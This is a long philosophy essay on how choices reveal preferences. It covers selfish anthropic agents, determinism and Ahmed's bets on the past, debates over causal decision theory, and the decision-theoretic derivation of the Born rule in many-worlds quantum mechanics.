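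The two kinds of selfishness differ only in one entry, the value of a world in which only Snow White exists. Beluga's gnome fills in this entry when it looks at an empty room. A commenter under *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* noted that Armstrong had singled out this case, and proposed that the gnome then use the part of the absent person's utility function that doesn't refer to her. For a selfish person that part is zero, which gives the physically selfish column and a limit of 2/3. So the dispute is about how a selfish person values a world without her. A utility function restricted to centred worlds that contain her doesn't assign such a world any value, not even zero.

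An objection Dai made to Armstrong's early proposal counts against 1/2. Suppose the machine always fills room 1 and fills room 2 only on tails. A woman who learns that she is in room 2 should pay up to £1 for the ticket, since the coin must have landed tails. If she learns that she is in room 1, a limit of 1/2 seems right, because the machine would have filled that room either way. So before she learns her room, she should be willing to pay more than 1/2, or a trader who knew her habits could exploit the change. A limit of 2/3 fits these figures, because with a 2/3 chance of being in room 1, the ticket is worth 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. To keep the limit at 1/2, she would have to value the ticket at only 1/3 in room 1, and so bet on heads at two to one, although the coin is fair and her room would have been filled either way.

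For someone who is selfish in the ordinary sense, then, 2/3 seems the better limit. She doesn't have to accept it, since a psychologically selfish person can say that she cares about different people once her situation and her copy's differ. But her values would then change with what she learns, which is what made Dai's egoists unstable. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. He would also infer who counts as the same person from what an agent cares about, which reverses the usual order of explanation.

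The prices alone wouldn't settle what that is. A woman who pays 60p for the ticket may think tails has a probability of 1/2 and care about the sum of everyone's winnings, or she may think it has a probability of 2/3 and care only about her own. Armstrong takes such cases to show that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. Dai's updateless theory also treats halfers and thirders as having different preferences, but Dai is less sure that this solves anything and asks where those preferences are supposed to come from.

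## What choices reveal if the universe is deterministic

The price Armstrong's ticket buyer is willing to pay fits more than one account of what she believes and cares about. Anyone who infers preferences from choices faces this difficulty. Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice in 1938 because he wanted to free economics from claims about people's mental states. His definition requires that people choose among several options, but if determinism is true, it is hard to say in what sense they do.

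### Choosing from a set of options

In the simplest version of the definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A is at least as good as B for an agent if and only if she chooses A from some set of options that also contains B. A single choice therefore doesn't show whether she prefers A or is indifferent between the two, a problem Savage also faced. To conclude that Emily preferred the red mug she bought to the blue one, an observer would have to know that she would never choose the blue one from a set containing both.

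Economists represent this information with a *choice function*, which specifies the acceptable options in every set the agent might face. Five mugs can form 26 sets of two or more, and no shopper faces all 26. So the definition relies on what people *would* choose, whether or not the universe is deterministic. Economists usually add the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which requires that if an agent chooses A when B is available, she never finds B acceptable in a set containing A unless she also finds A acceptable.

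Amartya Sen objected that a person's choice between two options can depend on what other options are available. For example, a visitor would rather stay at a friend's house for tea than go home. On his next visit, the friend offers him a choice of tea or cocaine, and he leaves in a hurry. He has now chosen tea over going home and going home over tea, so under the simple definition he is indifferent between them. This is clearly wrong, because his choice changed when he learned something about his friend from the offer of cocaine. Treating tea with a friend who offers cocaine as a different option restores the axiom, but then one needs a rule for which differences count, as in Maurice's case.

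The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Someone who picks one sweet over another may simply prefer it, but a student's choice of degree depends on what she thinks it will lead to. If she enrols in history because she wants to be a judge and wrongly believes that judges need a history degree, we can infer little from her choice about how much she likes history.

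Even when we know someone's beliefs, their choices may not reveal their preferences. Grüne, in *Rational Causes*, describes a man called Hans who loves his grandmother's money and is also fond of her. He usually visits her to secure his place in her will, but once he went purely out of fondness. The visits look the same, and either motive would make sense of them. Grüne concludes that preferences are theoretical concepts, which we attribute to people to explain and predict what they do. The options must not be too specific for this purpose, because a preference between two fully detailed courses of events could explain only an exact repetition of a past choice. Shah's utility function has a similar problem, since it describes outcomes so finely that it fits any behaviour.

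### When the past allows only one action

These objections all grant that the person had several options. Suppose that determinism is true and Anna plays her sonata to the end. The state of the world that morning and the laws together ruled out her breaking off. If an option is available only when it is compatible with the actual past and the actual laws, finishing was her only option. Choosing it from a set of one shows that she finds finishing at least as good as finishing, and the same goes for every other choice that anyone makes. (If every quantum outcome occurs, the alternative does happen in another branch, which raises different problems.)

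The forum post *Decisions ontologically shifting to determinism* describes the conflict in terms of brain states. Each choice a person might make would require a different brain state, but at the moment of decision her brain is already in one particular state. The post proposes adding the other options back as counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different.

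However, people can still have preferences in a deterministic universe. Determinism restricts which states can follow which, but it doesn't imply that the world had to begin as it did or that no other laws were possible. The three-state universe discussed earlier had deterministic laws, and someone could still rank its histories. Likewise, Anna can prefer worlds in which she finishes to worlds in which she breaks off, even if the actual world's initial conditions permit only one of these outcomes. On the mental account, this ranking is a fact about her mind even if the past determined it, just as her height is a fact about her body even though the past determined that too.

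Anna's preferences can still affect what she does if determinism is true. Grüne argues that preferences are causally relevant to behaviour. If so, the past determines that Anna will finish partly by determining that she wants to. She can also deliberate using Jeffrey's averaging formula, which requires only that she give each possible act some probability. She can do that because she usually doesn't know which act the past has determined until she decides.

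Determinism is a problem only for the behavioural account, on which Anna's preference for finishing consists in choosing to finish when she could have chosen otherwise. Its defenders need a sense of "could have" that is compatible with determinism.

### What makes an option available

On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, we find out what would have happened if Anna had broken off by considering worlds that match ours until shortly before she does so. A small violation of our laws then occurs, just enough to make her stop, and afterwards everything follows our laws again. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed gives the example of Richard Nixon and the button on his washing machine. In the closest worlds where Nixon presses it, a neuron in his brain may fire that did not fire in ours. Lewis denied that this gives people miraculous powers. In his view, an ordinary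 person under determinism cannot break a law, but can do something such that, if they did it, a law would have been broken.

This reading keeps almost everything about Anna, including her preferences, the same until the last moment, which helps an observer who wants to know what those preferences allow. But she then stops because of a stray event in her brain, so what she does in such a world may not show what she wants.

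One can instead keep the laws and change the past. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, mentions work by Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer that suggests this approach. Under a deterministic law, two worlds that differ tonight must have differed at every earlier moment. So if Anna had stopped playing, the world would have been different this morning, last year and ten million years ago. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, notes that these differences might be very small. Perhaps a few particles were in slightly different places, and nobody could have noticed before tonight. Still, it is strange to say that the distant past would have been different if Anna had stopped playing.

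Both approaches have some strange consequences. McNamara (2024) explains in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* that, on the standard theory of counterfactuals, if the laws are deterministic, then had anything in the present been different, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Brian Hedden adds in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* that this dependence isn't causal. Anna can't cause the laws or the past to be different, even if one of them would have been different had she acted otherwise.

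The philosopher Christian List argued in 2014 that what an agent can do should be judged at the level of description suited to agents. Suppose that at eight o'clock the particles in Anna's room could be in either of two exact states, X or Y. In both, she is at the piano and hasn't decided how long to play. Under deterministic laws, X leads to her finishing and Y to her breaking off. Each exact state allows only one future, but the psychological description fits both states and so allows two, which makes the process indeterministic at this coarse-grained level.

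List defends this openness against the objection that it is only our ignorance of the exact state. He argues that psychology and the social sciences are our best theories of agents, and that these theories describe people as having options. His reading suits economists, who already describe options at this level. But it does not settle cases where something the agent cares about depends on whether the exact state was X or Y.

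An option might also count as open simply because it is open from the deliberator's standpoint. Ahmed uses a similar idea when he assumes that if someone is free to do either of two things, there is some point in her deliberating about which to do. In an example of John Locke's, a man wakes in a room with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays, not knowing that the door is locked. He could not have left, but his staying is still evidence of what he prefers, because he thought he could leave. If he had known about the lock, his staying would not have been evidence of this. So the inference from choice to preference seems to depend on the options a person believes she has, which supports Hausman's point about beliefs.

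A defender of the behavioural account can also compare preferences to fragility. A glass that nobody ever strikes can be fragile, because it would break if struck, even if determinism implies that nobody was ever going to strike it. Similarly, Emily can be disposed to buy a mug if the shop has one, and a glass if it has sold out of mugs. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) observe that philosophers who base people's abilities on their dispositions, or on what they would do if they chose differently, will probably say that a person can do things the past has determined she will not do.

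To find out whether Emily prefers mugs to glasses, an observer needs to know what she would do if the shop offered her different things. She doesn't have to be able to do two different things in exactly the same state of the world, just as a fragile glass doesn't have to be able to remain whole when it breaks. Determinism doesn't prevent the observer from knowing what she would do. It may even help, since under indeterminism there might be no fact about which item she would have chosen.

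But dispositions still concern what someone would do if circumstances were different. To say what Emily would have done in a shop without mugs, we have to imagine either that the laws of nature were broken or that the past was different. Usually it doesn't matter which we imagine, because nothing she wants depends on an extra neuron firing or on where certain particles were in the distant past. Ahmed constructed a choice in which the difference does matter.

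### Betting on the past

Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P. She must take one of them.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Roughly, P is the proposition that the past caused Suzie to take Bet 2. In Ahmed's more exact version, she accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it, and P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers her hand. Suzie believes Billy, is certain of determinism, and knows that she can't affect the past or the laws.

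Suppose first that she holds the past fixed, as Lewis does. Whichever bet she considers taking, the world in 10 million BC was just as it actually was, so P has the same truth value in both cases. If p is her probability for P, the expected values of the bets are

Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

According to *causal decision theory*, people should judge acts by what they would bring about. Suzie's choice can't bring about P or prevent it, and Bet 1 pays $9 more whether or not P is true, so Bet 1 is better whatever p is.

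Now suppose she holds the laws fixed. If she takes Bet 1, the past didn't determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, the past did determine it, so P is true and she wins $1. The other two outcomes in the table would violate the laws, so Bet 2 is better by $2.

Ahmed thinks that Bet 2 is obviously right, and reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred it. A bookmaker who repeatedly offered the two bets could be certain of taking a dollar each time from anyone who kept choosing Bet 1. Suzie can win Bet 1 only if someone or something breaks the laws of nature. To make the mistake clearer, Ahmed compares taking it to betting $1 at ten to one that the laws will fail within the next five minutes, and taking Bet 2 to betting that they will hold, which Suzie is certain they will.

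What an observer infers about Suzie's preferences from her choice depends on whether he assumes that she holds the past or the laws fixed. If she takes Bet 1 and he assumes that she holds the past fixed, he will conclude that she wants more money. If he assumes that she holds the laws fixed, he will conclude that she wants less, since she chose to lose a dollar when she could have won one. If she takes Bet 2, he will draw the opposite conclusion under each assumption.

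| Observed choice | If she holds the past fixed | If she holds the laws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | she prefers having more money | she prefers having less money |
| Bet 2 | she prefers having less money | she prefers having more money |

The observer may know all the chooser's beliefs about P, determinism and the payoffs and still not know which column to use. This problem goes further than Hausman's objection, because two people with the same beliefs and the same love of money could choose differently.

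List's reading seems to favour Bet 2. A psychological description of Suzie doesn't determine the exact state of the world in 10 million BC, so both bets are open to her at the psychological level. But if the laws hold, P is false in every history in which she takes Bet 1 and true in every history in which she takes Bet 2. The deliberator's standpoint is less helpful, because Suzie can regard both bets as open without having decided which *combinations* of a bet and a past to take seriously.

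### Can a causal theorist choose Bet 2?

One way to get the sensible answer is to remove the two impossible outcomes from the table. Suzie is certain that she won't get either, so it seems she only needs to compare losing $1 with winning $1. Ahmed replies that a causal decision theorist can't do this. Suppose P is true and Suzie takes Bet 2. According to Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, she would have won $10 if she had taken Bet 1. Causal decision theorists evaluate Bet 1 by asking what would happen if she took it, so they must give that outcome some weight, even though it would require a breach of the laws of nature.

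Another suggestion is that Suzie does influence whether P is true. Some philosophers think that A causes B if producing A is a way to control B, and by this standard she causes the past to have been one that led to her choice. Ahmed answers that everyone would then constantly be causing the distant past causes of their own actions, and he doubts that this is a theory of causation at all.

Giving up determinism doesn't help much either. Ahmed imagines chancy laws under which some past state Q accompanies Bet 1 with a probability of only 20 per cent and Bet 2 with a probability of 80 per cent. Let Bet 1 now win $3 if Q is true and lose $1 if it is false, and let Bet 2 win $1 if Q is true and lose $3 if it is false. Bet 1 pays $2 more either way, so causal decision theorists still recommend it. But given what each choice indicates about Q, the expected values are

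Bet 1: 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2

Bet 2: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

A causal theorist also can't solve the problem simply by holding the laws fixed instead of the past, because Kment rewords the bet. In Ahmed's version, P refers to the *actual* laws and to whatever past a world has. In Kment's, it refers to the *actual* state of the world yesterday and to whatever laws a world has. The two propositions have the same truth value in our world, and Suzie should take Bet 2 in both versions. But if she now imagines acting differently under the same laws, Kment's proposition keeps its truth value, and Bet 1 again looks $9 better. Whether she holds the past or the laws fixed, someone can word a bet so that her reasoning leads her to choose badly.

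Sandgren and Williamson propose a smaller change, which they call selective causal decision theory. On this theory, a person should give no weight to an outcome if she is certain that bringing it about would violate the actual laws. For each act separately, she removes such outcomes and rescales her probabilities for the rest, and then she reasons as a causal decision theorist would. This leaves only the loss of $1 for Bet 1 and only the gain of $1 for Bet 2.

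Sandgren and Williamson explain the idea with the case of Simone, who can bet on a proposition H about the past. She is 99 per cent confident that H is true. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it isn't. But she knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. The bet is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10, or almost $9,900, by ordinary causal reasoning. Yet if she bets, H must have been false, and she will lose $10. They accept that if H is true, Simone would win the car by betting, but they think this is irrelevant to her decision and that betting in the hope of winning would be wishful thinking.

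Their proposal leaves everyday decisions alone. Someone who believes in determinism knows that some outcomes would require a breach of the laws, but usually not which ones, so she goes on taking them all seriously. This makes the proposal attractive as an account of how people choose. Kment, however, has a counterexample. Suppose that someone tossed a coin yesterday, with a 40 per cent chance of heads, and that Suzie doesn't know how it landed. She can now win $1 in either of two ways:

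- by raising her hand, if P is true *or* the coin landed heads
- by lowering her hand, if P is true *and* the coin landed tails

If she raises her hand, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has probability 0.4. If she lowers it, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, which has probability 0.6. She should therefore lower her hand. But each act could lead to a win or a loss without breaking the laws, so selective causal decision theory removes no outcomes. With the past held fixed, the chance of winning is 0.6p + 0.4 if she raises her hand and 0.6p if she lowers it, so the theory recommends raising it. Sandgren and Williamson identify outcomes too coarsely here, because winning is possible in both cases but one of the ways of winning is not.

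### Kment's hybrid

Kment's own theory uses these finer possibilities. He holds that a person should evaluate each act by assuming it is compatible with all the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. If taking Bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws, P is false, and Bet 1 is worth −$1. If taking Bet 2 is compatible with them, P is true, and Bet 2 is worth $1. The theory also gives the right answer in the case with the coin.

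If someone is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine her choice, she should think that only the act she will actually perform is compatible with them. So when she evaluates an act on the assumption that it is possible, she is in effect evaluating it on the assumption that she performs it, as evidential decision theorists recommend. Someone who is certain that her choice is not determined should reason as causal decision theorists do. Someone who is unsure should use a weighted average of the two evaluations, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks it is that her choice is determined.

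This has a large effect in *Newcomb's problem*. A person can take an opaque box alone or take it with a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a reliable predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, since the contents are already settled and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

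Suppose she is 99 per cent confident in the prediction and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain her choice is not determined, then on Kment's theory taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is certain it is determined, the values are $990,000 and $11,000. The change is sudden, because the first pair applies even if she thinks the past made one choice 99.99 per cent likely, and the second applies once she thinks the past left no chance of the other.

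Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because her probability for the million, assuming that a given act is possible, changes just as suddenly. This explains the jump, but a critic may take it as a reason to doubt that she should evaluate acts on that assumption. It is hard to believe that a one in ten thousand chance of acting differently should matter so much. Someone unsure about determinism will get intermediate values, so few people would face the full jump.

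If Kment is right, an observer also needs to know what people think about determinism. Someone who takes only the opaque box may be trying to get rich if she is certain that her choice is determined. If she is certain that it isn't, then by her own reckoning taking one box costs her $1,000, so the observer should look for another motive.

### Elga's proof

In many theories of choice, one evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it, adjusting her probabilities in some way, and averaging the value of the resulting possibilities. Elga calls these theories suppositional and proves that none of them can give the answers that causal decision theorists want in two particular cases. So these theorists did not just overlook a better version of causal decision theory.

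Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold. Suzie thinks D is more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she now raises her hand. If D is true, H is true if and only if she raises her hand. The letters below stand for whatever probabilities a suppositional theory assigns.

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | neither |
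|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she doesn't | 0 | d | e | f |

In Elga's first case, *Betting on the Laws*, Suzie endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by not doing so, and she wants only to be right. Since she thinks D is more likely than not, it seems obvious that she should endorse it. For a suppositional theory to agree, the probability of being right must be higher if she raises her hand:

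a > d + f

In his second case, *Newcomb on the Past*, she greatly prefers H to be true and slightly prefers not to raise her hand. Causal decision theorists will tell her not to raise it, because she can't affect H. This advice has to hold however much she cares about H and however little she cares about her hand. So supposing that she raises her hand must not make H any more likely:

a + b ≤ d

The second condition implies that a is at most d − b, and the first implies that a is greater than d + f. So b + f is less than zero, which is impossible because b and f are probabilities.

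Suzie knows that she can't affect the past or the laws, so one would expect her probabilities for H and D to stay the same whichever act she supposes. In a related result, Elga proves that this is impossible if Suzie thinks D is more likely than not. The problem is that her confidence in deterministic laws forces her to treat the past or the laws as if they varied with her choice.

Elga lists several possible responses. One can deny that Suzie should endorse D in the first case, perhaps because one thinks that the laws only summarize what happens, so people's choices help determine them. One can accept that she should raise her hand in the second case, as evidential decision theorists do, and tolerate this as advice for someone with very odd values. One can also give up suppositional theories, or deny that the two cases are real decisions.

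Sandgren and Williamson's selective theory departs from ordinary causal reasoning in the second case but doesn't solve the first, which they take up in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021). They argue there that ordinary causal decision theory is biased against deterministic theories, since it recommends denying Newtonian physics however confident one is in it. They blame the standard way of evaluating counterfactuals rather than causal decision theory itself. Kment objects that they need different repairs for the two kinds of bet, and that even the combined theory fails in the coin case. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon also doubts that their selective theory always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which was one of its main purposes.

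Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends causal decision theory against the proof. She treats the laws as predictors of the agent's choice and stresses that causal advice can depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. She uses this to reject Elga's assumption that a causal theorist must handle both cases by subjunctively supposing each act from the same initial probabilities. Her reply fits the idea that a law can be evidence about a choice, as a reliable prediction can. But if the advice changes as Suzie becomes more confident about what she will do, an observer will need to know what she expects to do as well as what she wants.

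The philosopher James Joyce takes a different view of a version of Ahmed's bet in which the agent is confident but not certain that determinism is true. He argues that she faces no real choice if it is true, so she should consider only the possibility that it is false and take Bet 1. This would be a problem for the behavioural account of preference, because in a deterministic universe nobody would make a real choice in such cases for an observer to interpret. Kment doubts that determinism rules out real choice, because the past might determine an action by determining that someone makes a genuine decision to perform it.

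He also tests Joyce's reasoning with a bet on determinism. Someone who is very confident that determinism is true can choose between two bets. The first pays $1 million if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second costs $1 million if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. If she considers only the possibility that determinism is false, she will take the second bet to gain $1, even though she thinks she will very likely lose $1 million. This makes Joyce's approach hard to accept as general advice, although Joyce proposed it for a narrower case.

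### Separating what Suzie wants from how she reasons

An observer puzzled by Suzie's bet can offer her a choice between a dollar and nothing, with no conditions about the past or the laws. If she wants money, she will take the dollar, whether she holds the past or the laws fixed. Once he knows that she wants money, he can infer that she holds the past fixed if she took Bet 1, or that she doesn't if she took Bet 2. From the bet alone, he could not have inferred what she wants or what she holds fixed. So even if determinism is true, economists can use their usual methods to learn most of what people want, and Ahmed's bet tests how Suzie reasons rather than what she wants.

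This method fails when a person cares about the past itself. In *Newcomb on the Past*, Suzie cares about H for its own sake. If an observer sees someone like her raise her hand, he can't tell from this whether she wants H to be true and treats her act as a sign that it is, or doesn't care about H and simply enjoys raising her hand. He can check whether she usually enjoys raising her hand, but he can't offer her a choice between histories that differ in 1900. Every choice that bears on H also depends on how she treats the past and the laws. He would do better to ask her how she ranks the two histories.

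## What choices reveal if all quantum outcomes occur

The many-worlds interpretation is deterministic too, since the universe's quantum state at one time fixes its state at every later time. But Suzie either won or lost her bet, whereas someone who bets on a quantum measurement in a many-worlds universe both wins and loses. It isn't obvious what such a bettor could be trying to achieve, or what anyone could learn about the bettor's preferences by watching.

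Suppose a physicist is about to measure whether a particle's spin is up or down, and Anna can bet £5 at even odds on up. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2009) explains what such a choice involves if both results occur.

| | Branches with up | Branches with down |
|---|---|---|
| Anna bets | her successor gains £5 | her successor loses £5 |
| Anna declines | no gain or loss | no gain or loss |

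Both columns of this table belong to the single future that Anna's choice will produce, whereas the columns in Savage's similar-looking tables are rival possibilities. If she knows the quantum state, she knows what that future contains. She chooses between two arrays of branches, and each branch has its own weight and payoff. Wallace treats the preparation of the particle, the measurement and the payout as a single physical transformation of the quantum state, and the agent ranks these transformations.

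Wallace argues that Anna's concern for her future is always concern for a later person who is related to her in the right way, and he sees no reason why such a person should matter less to her because there are several of them. This is his reply to a sceptic who might object that the £5 goes to a copy of Anna.

In ordinary quantum theory, the *Born rule* states that a result's probability equals its weight. Anna can likewise use the weights to average the utilities of the payoffs. If up has a weight of 0.7 and she values money in proportion to its amount, the bet is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2, so she takes it. Someone who thinks only one result will occur, and that up has a probability of 0.7, does the same calculation. As Wallace points out, the two would make the same choices between bets.

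### Whether Anna also makes the other choice

A common worry is that if everything possible happens, Anna also declines the bet in some branch. Seeing her take it would then reveal nothing, because an observer in that branch sees her refuse.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, thinks this mistakenly assumes that a decision is itself a quantum measurement, with each option realised on some branch. In the cases that interest her, the agent chooses one array of branches. Every branch in that array comes about, and the rejected array does not.

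In a footnote to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), the philosopher Huw Price observes that there is always a small chance that something will thwart an intention. In a many-worlds universe, someone who decides to bet will therefore have some successors who bet and some who don't. Price asks how anyone could then make an effective choice between two gambles, and suspects that this gives a new argument for fatalism.

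Anna's choice can still reveal what she wants, because branches differ in weight. Suppose that if she resolves to bet, her successors bet in branches with a total weight of 0.999 and fail to in the rest, and that if she resolves to decline, these weights are reversed. Her two resolutions then produce very different arrays. If betting is worth 2 to her and declining 0, resolving to bet is worth 1.998 and resolving to decline 0.002. An observer who sees her bet has good evidence of what she wants, just as he would if her brain had a one in a thousand chance of misfiring in a universe with a single course of events.

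The evidence would be worthless if Anna had let another measurement decide for her. The branches where she bets and where she declines would then have equal weight, and an observer who saw her bet would learn only that she was willing to let the measurement decide. How much a choice reveals therefore depends on the empirical question of how far quantum events in a person's brain or surroundings affect what she does. But this reply to the worry relies on treating low-weight branches as unimportant, and someone who cares equally about everything that occurs need not agree.

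### Equal weights and erased records

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that rationality requires people to treat the branches' weights as probabilities when they make choices. Wallace turned his argument into a formal proof. If the proof works, many-worlds theorists can derive the rule that people should match their probabilities to the objective chances when they know them. Other theorists can't derive this rule, and most philosophers simply postulate it. Savage's axioms don't imply it, since they allow a person to give heads a probability of 99/100 for a coin that looks fair.

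The argument starts with two outcomes of equal weight. In Wallace's version, which Price quotes in *Probability in the Everett World*, up and down each have weight 1/2. Game 1 gives Anna a prize if the result is up, and Game 2 gives her the same prize if it is down.

1. Anna cares only about the prize, so she doesn't mind if someone erases the record of the result after the payout.
2. Game 1 followed by erasure leaves a branch of weight 1/2 with a prize and a branch of weight 1/2 without one, and no trace of the spin in either. Game 2 followed by erasure leaves exactly the same state.
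3. Anna has no reason to prefer one way of producing this state to another, since the two ways differ only for a fraction of a second.
4. She is therefore indifferent between Game 1 and Game 2.

Someone who wants the prize and doesn't care which result it depends on treats the results as equally probable. The same reasoning works for any number of equally weighted branches. Wallace says the argument would fail in a universe where only one result occurs, because there would be a further fact about which result was going to happen. Anyone who knew that fact would bet accordingly, even if the results were symmetric.

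### Unequal weights and subdivided branches

Now suppose that up has a weight of 2/3 and down a weight of 1/3, and that Anna gets £9 for up and nothing for down. Before the payout, the physicist lets the particle interact with a second system that splits the up branch into two equal parts.

| Spin | Weight at first | State of the second system | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | 2/3 | a | 1/3 |
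| up | | b | 1/3 |
| down | 1/3 | c | 1/3 |

There are now three branches of equal weight, and Anna gets £9 in two of them. By the result for equal weights, each counts for a third, so the gamble is worth 9/3 + 9/3 + 0/3 = 6. If Anna doesn't care whether the physicist used the second system, the gamble must also be worth 6 without it. So an up branch of weight 2/3 counts twice as much as a down branch of weight 1/3. The same subdivision works for any weights that are fractions, and a further step extends the result to irrational weights.

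### What the argument forbids people to care about

The last step assumes that a rational person is indifferent to mere branching, by which Wallace means branching that doesn't reward or punish any of her successors. Deutsch's corresponding assumption is that she doesn't care how the physicist carries out the measurement. Greaves shows how strong the assumption is with the example of someone who cares equally about each of her successors, whatever their weights. With one up branch and one down branch, she values the gamble at £4.50. If the up branch is split in two, she values it at £6, so she would pay up to £1.50 for the split. She can accept every earlier step and reject only the last.

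*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) examines three of Wallace's arguments for indifference to branching. One is that dividing an outcome into equally good parts makes no difference to a decision. The paper objects that it does make a difference if the division changes the probabilities. Another is that branching happens constantly and everywhere, so nobody could take it into account in practice. The most important is that there is no such thing as the number of branches.

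Greaves argues that caring equally about each successor is incoherent. Branches are only approximately separate, and a slightly different description of the quantum state can greatly change their number without changing their total weight. How finely we divide the universe into branches is partly arbitrary, and many of the processes that cause branching involve continuous quantities such as position.

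*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) replies that a person could do without an exact number of branches if the ratio of winning to losing branches were reasonably stable. She might also ignore branches with tiny weights, which other branches can disturb, and count only the more stable ones. This would work if such a ratio existed, but Greaves's point is that an arbitrary choice of how finely to divide the branches can change the relative numbers dramatically, and then counting gives no guidance.

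The argument for equal weights also restricts preferences. Its third step requires Anna to care only about the state that the games leave behind, a requirement Wallace calls *state supervenience*. Jansson points out in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability* that this requirement doesn't follow from physicalism and determinism. These imply that Anna's preferences depend on her present physical state and that each act has a definite result, but not that she must ignore how that result came about.

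This repeats the dispute about world states and histories. Someone who wants to have really played a sonata will not be indifferent between two processes just because they end in the same state. Wallace's best defence of such indifference is that a branching history has no real structure below a certain level of detail, so nobody can care about finer details except through their larger consequences. That seems reasonable for a fraction of a second in a laboratory, but it would not be a good reason to ignore something as long as the sonata's slow movement.

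Price's own objection to the equal-weight step features an agent he calls Heretic, who knows that up and down each have a weight of 1/2 but makes decisions as if up had 1/3 and down 2/3. She therefore prefers Game 2, and the erasure doesn't change her mind. Price concludes that Wallace has assumed what he set out to prove, namely that the actual weights should guide choice.

After erasure the two games leave the same state, so Heretic's preference requires her to value a branch with a prize more if it had a down result in its past. If she does, her preferences violate state supervenience; otherwise her preference is inconsistent. The argument therefore succeeds against people who care only about later states, but it doesn't show that everyone must care only about those states.

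### Weights as degrees of caring

Greaves thinks that the Born rule is right but that the proof can't persuade anyone who doubts it, because its assumption that a rational person is indifferent to how a measurement works is no more obvious than the rule itself. She proposes that the weights are a *caring measure*, which represents how much a rational person cares about each of her successors.

In her example, you have to decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If you sign, someone will force-feed olives, which you hate, to your successor who sees up, and your successor who sees down will get chocolate. If you don't sign, nobody eats anything. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, nothing is worth 0 and olives are worth −1, and let w be the weight of the down branches. Signing is then worth

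w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1

so you should sign if w is more than 1/2. In a universe with a single outcome, you would sign because you thought chocolate more likely than olives. Here both will certainly happen, and you sign because you care more about the successor who gets the chocolate. Greaves finds it natural to say that there is more of that successor, though he is no more real than the other.

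Greaves compares a rational person's concern for branches with more weight to ordinary self-interest. If a person is only a series of stages with the right causal connections, we can ask why the present stage should care about the later ones. Greaves thinks the only answer is that caring about them is what self-interest is. In her view, the concern for branches with more weight may be just as basic, and a systematic alternative is very hard to find.

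Wei Dai has a similar idea about probability in general. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he considers four readings of the weights we give to possible histories of the world. They might represent beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, how real each world is, or how much one cares about each world. All four seem arbitrary to him, because the weights a person starts with before observing anything would have to express total ignorance, and no particular set of weights does. He leans towards the last reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

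Greaves compares branches within one possible world, using weights supplied by physics, while Dai compares whole possible worlds, using weights supplied by the agent. A commenter asked Dai why he shouldn't then care only about worlds in which everything turns out as he wishes. Dai replied that the commenter doesn't actually care only about those worlds, and asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if he learned that every possible world is real. This is a good answer to someone who already cares about the usual worlds, but it offers no criticism of someone who doesn't. Greaves wants to be able to call a person who ignores the weights irrational, whereas Dai would say only that she has unusual preferences.

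### Price's objection

Price accepts that if every outcome occurs, the weights must represent degrees of caring rather than uncertainty. But he thinks this undermines the proof. The many-worlds interpretation adds a new object to reality, the whole array of branches, and people can have preferences about it. As he puts it, "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference." Averaging utilities by weight is one way to rank arrays, and it isn't irrational to rank them in other ways.

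Price illustrates this with a swimmer who loses his right leg to a shark. A clinic offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy, and he accepts because the risks are small. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the copy's good leg, and leave a legless twin in another ward, which makes him much less happy about the operation. Price reports that the discomfort would be no smaller if the other ward were in another branch with a very low weight.

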